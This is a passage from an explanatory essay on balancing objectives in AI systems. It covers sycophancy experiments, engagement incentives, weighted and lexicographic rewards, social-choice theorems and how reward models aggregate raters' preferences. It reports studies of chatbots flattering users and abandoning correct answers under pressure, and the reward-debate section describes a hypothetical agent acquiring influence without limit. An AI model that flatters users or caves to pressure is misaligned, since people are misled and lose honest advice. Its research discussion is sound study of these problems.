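A further experiment with 1,099 people comes closer to testing the earlier result. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it adds to the suspicion that part of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot.

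The evidence on self-image is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In the three-week study, when people compared themselves with the average person, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher than those who used the neutral one.

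The finding that people like sycophantic answers has held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

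### Results from a newer model

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. One instructed the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two instructed it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no such instructions.

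In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. All four versions tested were about equally accurate on questions without pressure, so the differences came from how they responded to disagreement rather than from what they knew.

Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions in three sets of tests. If this is generally true, a company that cares about ratings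 has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic than the baseline, but it has a reason not to make it much less so.

A separate group of 198 people used the chatbot to get feedback on two emails. The experiment found no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails between versions, so it gives no evidence that the objective version's feedback was more useful. The tasks were short and may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and an AI model graded the emails. The researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so they could not tell whether people would prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

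People may have disliked only the way the objective version disagreed with them, which its developers could perhaps improve. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each answer in both a warm style and a machine-like one. Critical answers affected people's judgement about equally in either style, so a developer could probably add warmth without losing the benefit of honesty. However, warmth did not significantly raise the quality ratings, so it may not close the gap in approval.

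### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it pays attention to whether they return because this shows the chatbot is useful.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' crisps model, the considered self controls return visits, which gives this view some support. But HH raised the rate of return, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self can tell when something is bad for it. People usually know when they have eaten too many crisps, but someone whose chatbot supports her in a quarrel may just conclude that she was right. In the live conversations, people called the flattering chatbot objective or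 fair about as often as others described the critical one that way.

Pressure to raise usage continued after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Outside experts found it safer, but some users found it colder. In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a list of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a target by making its chatbot more useful, but users gained through flattery would count just as much. Advertising could add to the pressure, because a company that earns money from each advertisement makes more from longer conversations, whereas a fixed subscription brings in the same amount regardless of their length.

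Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims by testing how its models behave. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers can also run tests like Cheng and colleagues' on any public model. But outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives to users' ratings, how a rejected version performed, or whether staff objected to a launch. They know some of this about HH because employees talked to reporters and OpenAI chose to explain itself.

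### Is it paternalistic to override approval?

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's staff argued about people who had become attached to companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology. Some worried about these people, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

There is a good case for the second view. A developer that discounts its users' ratings replaces their idea of what is good for them with its own. It knows very little about most of their lives and has commercial interests that may bias its judgement. Many people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel want comfort and know that it has heard only one side. Some of those who disliked GPT-5 felt that they had lost a friend, and this loss matters even if GPT-5 gave better advice. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study had tried the alternatives before they chose the sycophantic chatbot.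 People have also long excused interference by predicting gratitude that never came.

The main reply is that a user's later judgement is also her own. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings counts what the learner thinks a minute after reading an answer and ignores what she thinks after the exam. If it counted her later view, it would still be deferring to her, and she would know more by then about whether the answer had helped. The company could ask learners in September how strictly they want the chatbot to mark their work, then ask after the exam which answers they were glad to have had, so it would not have to guess.

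Relying on users' later judgement has limits. That judgement can be unfair, as when a learner blames sound advice for a bad result. Flattery can also distort it. A man whose chatbot persuaded him that he was right may lose his friend because he never apologises, and still think the advice was good. A developer would therefore need to check what happened to users as well as what they say about it. Some users will also want agreement now and still be glad of it in a year, so their later judgement gives a developer no reason to override their approval.

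A less intrusive option would be to tell people about sycophancy and let them decide. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again, but the warning did not significantly reduce their certainty that they were right or increase their willingness to make amends. The results do not rule out a small effect, but a warning does not seem to be enough for people to discount flattery. This weakens the argument that an informed user's choice settles the matter.

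The charge of paternalism also applies only when a developer overrides users for their own good. When a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person may be owed an apology but cannot rate the conversation. A developer that gives weight to that person's interests may misjudge those interests, but it is not being paternalistic towards the user.

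## Trade-offs between measures: weights, minimum standards and priorities

If the tutoring company replaces its current system, S, with policy R, learners go from 4 to 6, teachers from 3 to 6 and the company from 4 to 5. R therefore Pareto-dominates S, meaning that it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. Once the company has chosen an option on the frontier, it can't switch to one that is better for one party without making another party worse off.

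P, Q and R are all on the frontier, so any choice among them will disappoint someone. The table repeats their scores and adds two ways of combining them.

| Option | Learners | Teachers | Company | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 6.8 |
| Q | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 6.0 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5.4 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 3.8 |

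An option on the frontier can still be unfair. P is on it even though learners do worse under P than under S. The frontier also includes only options that somebody has thought of. If an engineer found a way to shorten learners' waits under R without making anyone else worse off, the improved version would replace R on the frontier. Such improvements may be possible for feeds too, since the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that reducing polarisation doesn't always reduce engagement.

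### What weights do

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, Q wins. If the company's score gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, P wins. R wins if the teachers' score gets enough weight. When the learners' and company's scores each have a weight of 1, R overtakes Q once the teachers' weight exceeds 4/3.

If every party's weight is above zero, the option with the highest weighted sum is always on the frontier, meaning that no other option is better for one party and no worse for the rest. Any such option would have a higher sum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on this classical result. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. If a company gave teachers no weight, two policies that differed only in how well they treated teachers would have the same sum, and the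 company could pick the one that was worse for them.

Weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If the learners' measure has a weight of 0.2 and the company's has a weight of 0.6, a one-point gain for the company offsets a three-point loss for learners. People who disagree over whether a weight should be 0.2 or 0.3 may find it easier to discuss how many points on one measure should offset a point on the other.

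Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on the units of each score. If the company reported its score out of 100 while everyone else still used 10, the equally weighted sums would be 97 for P, 72 for Q and 62 for R, even though the policies hadn't changed.

### Minimum standards

Many people would rather guarantee each group a minimum score than give it a weight. Suppose the company maximises its own score but guarantees learners at least 5. P fails this standard, and the company scores 6 under Q and 5 under R, so it chooses Q. If it also guarantees teachers at least 4, Q fails too and only R remains.

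The level of each minimum matters as much as the weights did. With the learners' minimum at 3 and no standard for teachers, the company could choose P. If its owners demanded at least 6 for themselves on top of the two original guarantees, no policy would pass. Someone also has to decide what to maximise once every group has reached its minimum. A policy that narrowly misses one minimum fails, however well it scores otherwise. If a new policy scored 9 for learners, 3.9 for teachers and 9 for the company, it would be rejected and the company would have to stay with R.

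In training, a standard usually turns back into a weight. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that constrained methods in deep reinforcement learning rely on Lagrangian relaxation, which adds the constraint to the reward. For the learners' standard, the system would maximise

company's score + λ × (learners' score − 5)

Training raises λ while the learners' level is below 5 and lowers it when the level is above 5. P scores 9 − 2λ and Q scores 6 + 4λ, so Q overtakes P once λ passes 0.5. When people set a minimum standard, they choose the learners' level and training determines the exchange rate. If they set a weight instead, they choose that rate themselves and accept whatever level results.

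That rate may stop working when the options change. Suppose the company leaves λ at 0.6 and then develops a policy worth 4 to learners and 10 to itself. The new policy scores 9.4 and Q scores 8.4, so the new policy ranks above Q even though it breaks the guarantee.

### A compromise that no weights favour

Suppose two teachers want the same block of lessons. The company can give it all to one of them, which the teachers score as (10, 0) or (0, 10), or split it clumsily, which both score as 4. If the first teacher's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, the options' weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the split never has the highest total, even though neither alternative is better for both teachers. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to weighted sums in general. On a graph, (4,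 4) lies below the straight line joining the other two points, and no set of weights can give such a point the highest total.

If the company tosses a coin to decide who gets the block, each teacher can expect an average of 5, which is better than the certain 4 from the split, so the split is no longer on the frontier. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* generalizes this point. In a standard class of problems with discounted rewards, the set of achievable averages is convex, so for every point on its frontier there are weights under which no other point scores higher.

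Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on how much each toss decides. If the company tosses every week, each teacher gets about half the lessons over a year, but if it tosses once for the whole year, one of them gets nothing. Someone who cares most about the worse-off teacher would give the single toss a 5 if they judged each teacher's prospects beforehand, but a 0 if they judged the result.

No choice of weights makes the even arrangement the only best option. With equal weights, favouring the first teacher every week, favouring the second every week and alternating all score 5, so training could settle on any of them. With any other weights, the highest score comes from favouring the same teacher every week. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) proves something similar for language models. When one answer has the highest weighted score, a model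 gets close to the maximum only by giving that answer nearly every time. A company that wanted an even split would need a different formula, such as one that maximises the lower of the two teachers' averages.

### Strict priority

Strict priority ranks the measures by importance. The company picks the option that is best on the most important measure and uses the next measure only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

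If learners come first, the company chooses Q, even if another policy lowered the learners' score by only a hundredth of a point and doubled everyone else's. Ties are rare when the top measure is this fine-grained, so the lower measures hardly ever affect the choice. Strict priority makes more sense when many options pass the top test equally well, as they might if the test were "never show one learner's messages to another".

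Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number can't represent every ordering of this kind, but *VSPO* (2026) proves that with a finite list of options, a large enough weight on the top measure gives the same choice as strict priority. If teachers come first and the company second, for example, R should win. Its strongest rival, P, gives the company 4 more points and teachers 2 fewer, so any teachers' weight above 2 is enough. But if the company could fine-tune its policies without limit, some policy might gain it a point while teachers lost only 0.001, and the weight would have to exceed 1,000. If that loss could be arbitrarily small, no weight would be large enough.

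Developers sometimes call a reward lexicographic even when it doesn't always put higher priorities first. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals, using what it describes as a lexicographic reward based on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. The paper says that counting every item gives the model more to learn from early in training. But the formula can rank proposals in the opposite order to the stated priorities, because a proposal that meets all five primary items earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary items earns 7.

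### Values without a common scale

People who use weights, minimum standards or priorities assume that they can ultimately compare the options. Some philosophers deny that this is always possible. They say that certain values, such as justice and mercy, are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the app could either publish each learner's progress, which would help parents judge the teachers, or keep it private, and a parent can't say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option, such as a free lesson, should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she didn't value the options equally, and no pair of numbers describes her view.

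The company has to do one or the other, and its choice will imply an exchange rate, but this doesn't show that the parent had such a rate in mind. She might choose differently next week without having learned anything new, so a system that treats her first choice as a measurement of her values will overstate how certain she is about them.

Even when a common scale exists, people may think it wrong to use it. A company might refuse on principle to sell learners' private messages, even if an advertiser offered a definite price. Zhou and colleagues argue that a single score is justified only when the objectives are measurable, commensurable, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. For example, they say a privacy violation does not become acceptable because the answer was helpful. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly object that a high score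 on one value in a weighted sum can hide a serious violation of another, and they want hard priorities in such cases.

Strict priorities are hard to apply to risks. Any app that stores learners' records has some chance of leaking them, so a company that gave strict priority to reducing this chance would never release one. It is more likely to set a maximum acceptable risk, and choosing that maximum means weighing privacy against usefulness.

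### Is one number enough?

Reinforcement learning usually uses a single number (a scalar) as the reward, rather than a list of numbers (a vector). *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent could learn a good deal by maximising reward, but deny that a single number is enough.

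Both sides agree that most tasks involve several goals. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot might maximise healthy eating, its user's positive feedback or the user's endorphin levels, and they say a scalar can represent weighted combinations of such goals. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss compromises that lie where the trade-off curve bends inward, and that a scalar can't represent some strict priorities.

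This answer only partly succeeds, because a scalar doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the company multiplied the two teachers' scores, the split would get 16 and the alternatives 0. Any consistent ranking of a finite list of outcomes can be written as a single score per outcome. So the objection applies to fixed weights and to priorities with unlimited fine-tuning, but not to every scalar.

The two papers also differ on which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one cumulative reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that one number is a list of length one, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers. But an agent that receives a list of scores still needs a rule for comparing, say, 9, 3 and 6 with 6, 6 and 5. If that rule is consistent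 over a finite set of outcomes, one number per outcome could represent it.

Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument, about changing priorities. An agent trained only on a total has to learn again when people's priorities shift, because the total doesn't show how much each measure contributed. If the tutoring company kept only the equally weighted sums, it would know that Q scored 18 and R scored 17, but not that the teachers' score was twice as high under R. If it kept the scores separate, it could switch to R at once when the teachers' score became a high enough priority.

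Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology, since animals pursue food, water, safety and company without any single signal that combines them. This does little to weaken Silver and colleagues' position, because evolution selects for reproduction alone and still produced those animals. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop internal goals in the same way, but they think it is more practical for designers to build in the separate goals.

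Vamplew and colleagues' last argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects and, to get more, learns to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this alarming because the reward doesn't limit what the agent may do to get pebbles. Using several rewards would help if one of them covered the harm, but the agent would still damage whatever they all left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Vamplew and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't guarantee control of an agent more capable than its overseers.

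Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* exactly when a scalar reward is enough to represent preferences over possible histories and over gambles between histories. A step-by-step reward, with a discount that may vary with events, can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
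|---|---|---|
| Completeness | People prefer one of any two options or are indifferent | The parent who can't compare privacy with openness |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | Preferring Q to R, R to P and P to Q |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference | A minimum standard for an average |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A safety rule that no gain can outweigh |
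| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event | Wanting today's topic to differ from yesterday's |

Developers can often repair a failure of the last condition by giving the system more information, such as a record of yesterday's topic. Minimum standards are harder to accommodate. Suppose the company wants to maximize its own score while keeping the teachers' average at 4 or above. It prefers R to Q, because Q gives teachers only 3. Now suppose it already uses R in half its regions and must choose between Q and R for the rest. Choosing Q would give teachers an average of 4.5, which meets the standard, and the company an average of 5.5, compared with 5 if it used R everywhere. The company now prefers Q to R, which violates independence. No single reward can represent this goal in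 every situation, although a weight may produce the right choice in a particular one.

Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the idea that reward is enough, because the answer depends on whether people's goals should meet the conditions. Their theorem also starts from one set of preferences. Learners, teachers and the company have three, which someone must combine before a single reward can represent them. Researchers still disagree about the premise. *LEMUR* (2026), for example, argues that a single reward can conflate distinct criteria, and trains a separate reward model for each kind of feedback.

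### Which objectives really conflict?

Trade-offs need settling only where objectives conflict, and some objectives for language models don't conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) paired helpfulness with each of seven other qualities and trained models with different weights on the two. Before training, they measured how often the two objectives favoured different answers to the same question. The table shows the results for the dataset in which people scored the answers.

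| Helpfulness paired with | How often the two favoured different answers | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | One |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | None |

In one experiment, correctness and helpfulness rose together, so a developer who let users choose between them would offer what Tsoi and Dönmez call a "false choice". Concision, however, conflicted with helpfulness. In another experiment, on a safety dataset, answers became more helpful but less safe as the weight on helpfulness increased.

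The method was less reliable on a dataset that GPT-4 had scored. Scores for helpfulness seldom conflicted with those for honesty, truthfulness or following instructions, yet training made every model worse on the second quality. The models had started to ramble, and some averaged about 970 words an answer and repeated themselves constantly. When the researchers blocked the repetition, scores on both qualities rose. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from the rambling, although the same reward model judged both sets of answers and may simply give repetitive answers lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez used small, older models, trained each version once and had no human judges, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

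Objectives can also conflict inside a reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did worse across a range of tests than those trained on only one. It attributes this to overlap between the parts of the network that handle each objective. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave each objective its own output layer on top of a shared model. They report gains on several objectives at once in mathematics, human values and tutoring conversations, with limited interference between objectives. Users can also change the weights without retraining the model.

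If a better design improves both objectives, the earlier model was below the frontier and its developers didn't yet have to trade one objective for the other. But no design can produce an answer that is both long and short. Similarly, although better training might raise learners' results under R, it can't give the same lesson to two teachers.

### Several measures instead of one score

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends that organisations use several measures rather than combining them into one score. It also recommends listening to people's own accounts and involving those a system affects most, starting when the organisation first develops the measures.

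One of their reasons is that several measures are harder to game than one. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, and others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Comparing the official figures with a patient survey exposed the problem, because 90% of patients were officially seen within four hours but only 69% of those surveyed said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky also cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and service to clients.

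One objection is that somebody still has to decide who gets the bonus. A lawyer may do well on four criteria and badly on three, and if the firm has no formula, the partners will weigh them privately. The tutoring company could publish all three scores for every policy and choose P "on balance" without disclosing that it had counted its own score three times as heavily as the learners'. If it published a formula that gave its own score a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, learners could at least see the weights and object to them.

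Adding a fairness measure might change very little at a company that puts other metrics first. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on interviews with people who work on ethics in technology companies, reports that their employers had many measures but gave priority to a few "North Star" metrics. In one case, staff needed irrefutable quantitative evidence before they could recommend anything that would reduce engagement.

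Managers can also hide judgement in a formula by adjusting the weights until their favourite policy wins. And a slate can't train a system by itself, because training needs some rule for comparing outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues propose a procedure that uses both a formula and a slate. Developers train a range of policies for different priorities and keep the scores separate, then someone selects a policy, reviews the results and revises the choice. The tutoring company could do this and publish its reasons, including the trade-off its choice implies. If it picked R over Q, it would be judging that a three-point gain for teachers outweighs a three-point loss for learners and a one-point loss for itself.

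## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into a single choice or score. A weighted sum is one such rule, but it requires a score from everyone. Majority voting requires only rankings, which are easier to collect.

Suppose the tutoring company gives learners, teachers and itself one vote each and compares the policies two at a time. Learners and the company prefer Q to R, learners and teachers prefer R to P, and teachers and the company prefer P to Q. Each party's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who studied the problem.

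The company could hold a knockout, but whoever sets the order would decide the winner. If Q and R meet first, Q beats R and then loses to P. If R and P meet first, Q wins, and if P and Q meet first, R wins. The company also has a choice about whether to give each party one vote. If every person had a vote instead, learners would far outnumber the others, and Q would win if the learners voted alike.

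### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a collective ranking of at least three options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Collective ordering:** the collective ranking covers all the options and never runs in a circle.
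- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails only the second condition. The Borda count, another voting rule, gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it and half a point for each tie. It always produces an ordering but fails independence. The table shows the Borda scores for the tutoring app, with and without the present system, S.

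| Options on the ballot | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| P, Q, R and S | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

Adding S breaks the tie in R's favour, although every party prefers R to S and nobody has changed their mind about the other three.

Few people would give up unanimity or accept a dictator, though a company that chooses the metric alone comes close to being one. Unrestricted domain is less important when preferences follow a simple pattern. If the only question were how strictly to mark homework, and everyone liked a policy less the further it was from their own ideal, majority voting would not produce a cycle. The tutoring company can't rely on this, because majority voting among its three parties already produces one. It could relax the second condition, since it needs only a decision, not a full ranking, and it could make that decision partly by lot.

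Independence is probably the easiest condition to drop, because it rules out useful evidence. If a learner ranks two other policies between Q and P, she may prefer Q to P by a wide margin. This evidence is crude, though, since it depends on which policies happen to be on the list. Asking people how strongly they prefer one policy to another would be better. But the economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds when the rule can use the strength of each person's preferences, unless it can also compare one person's gains with another's.

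### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by considering preferences over gambles. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence in the sense that Bowling and colleagues use: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them.
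2. The collective preferences meet the same conditions.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective preference is indifferent too.

Collective utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The third premise means that only individual utilities can affect collective utility. The first two mean that a half chance of an outcome counts exactly half as much as the outcome itself, for each person and for the group. Only a weighted sum has both properties. If the group must also prefer anything that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

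People who care about fairness may reject the second premise. Suppose the company is indifferent about which of the two teachers gets the block of lessons they both want. Independence then requires the company to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the block to the first teacher. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, but teachers and the company may disagree about how many learners would leave under R.

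Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights. The effect of equal weights depends on the units of each score, and the units of a person's utility are arbitrary. The next table shows the scores with the teachers' doubled and the others unchanged.

| Policy | Learners | Teachers, doubled | Company | New sum | Old sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 18 |
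| R | 6 | 12 | 5 | 23 | 17 |

Teachers would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles, but the equally weighted sum now favours R instead of Q. We therefore can't tell from their behaviour which scale is right.

One common remedy is to set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If the worst outcome is a breakdown of cooperation, the scores add up to about 1.64 for P, 1.82 for Q and 2.00 for R, so R wins. The remedy assumes that each party has the same amount at stake. If most teachers have another job and use the app for pocket money, while some learners need it to get into university, it gives teachers too much influence.

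People compare each other's gains and losses, and they often agree. Most would say that a teacher who loses half her income suffers more than a learner who waits an extra day for a lesson. They can support such judgements with facts about people's lives, but can't derive them from people's choices alone. Each party also has a reason to exaggerate its own losses.

### How a reward model handles disagreement

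Developers who train a chatbot on comparisons from many people also combine preferences, usually without deliberately choosing a rule. The standard method fits a single reward model to everyone's answers, as if they came from one somewhat inconsistent person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user".

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y by 3 units, and the other 40% prefer Y by 10. Assume for now that the units are the same for everyone. Y is then better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that links score gaps to choices, raters who prefer X pick it about 95% of the time, and raters who prefer Y almost never pick X. X therefore wins about 57% of comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. If the second group preferred Y by 100 units instead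 of 10, the result would hardly change, because those raters already choose Y nearly every time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on users' comparisons of its answers teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unaware that they could afford university.

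Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

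Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average utility rank answers the same way if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grants vary much more than opinions about other content. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which harms poorer students here but can also stop a few people with extreme demands from getting their way. Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

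The Borda count's sensitivity to the list of options is a practical problem for chatbots, because a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose engineers at the tutoring company add a slightly worse copy of Q, which every party ranks just below the original. P, Q and R were tied at 3 points each, but now P has 5, Q has 6 and R has 4. Q wins because it gains a point from every party for ranking above its copy. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates.

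The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score many answers, so they can go against even a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, which scores answers by adding up weighted features, can rank B above A when every rater prefers A. This can happen because the model is fitted to all the comparisons together, and getting that pair wrong may help it fit others. Some developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. In the idealised case, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A win with 51% of raters then counts as much as a win with 99%.

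### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of relying on comparisons by what they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case over all possible populations, people get half the average benefit they could have had. The researchers assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. By putting everyone on the same scale, they also assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

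If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited people. For the Borda count, they prove that distortion is never more than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
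| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse. A perfectly reliable person always picks the option she prefers, even if she barely prefers it, so we can't tell from her choice how much she cares. A less reliable person makes more mistakes when the options are close, so we can use how often she makes them to estimate how strong her preference is.

A population similar to the one in the proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Every option then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so A can't be distinguished from the others using the data. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, and every other option's is 0.08. If there are many options, any rule will usually fail to choose A.

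Asking each person more than one question could help distinguish groups with different preferences, because the same users would keep choosing A. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. But developers would need a method that keeps each person's answers together instead of pooling everyone's, as the usual method does.

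#### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to fitting a reward model, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game in which two policies produce answers and people choose between them, and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average. If there is no limit on how far training may move the model, this policy is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the options.

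In the tutoring app, the maximal lottery picks P, Q and R, each with probability one third. On average, learners get 6, teachers 4.3 and the company 6.7. Because each policy has the same chance, the rule doesn't have to break the cycle arbitrarily. A chatbot's answers are already somewhat random, so a lottery suits it better than it suits a teacher trying to plan her year.

The usual penalty for moving a model far from its starting point can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with β. Most comparisons in these cases involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns to score that answer well but misorders the two other answers that the language model mainly has to choose between. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in such cases.

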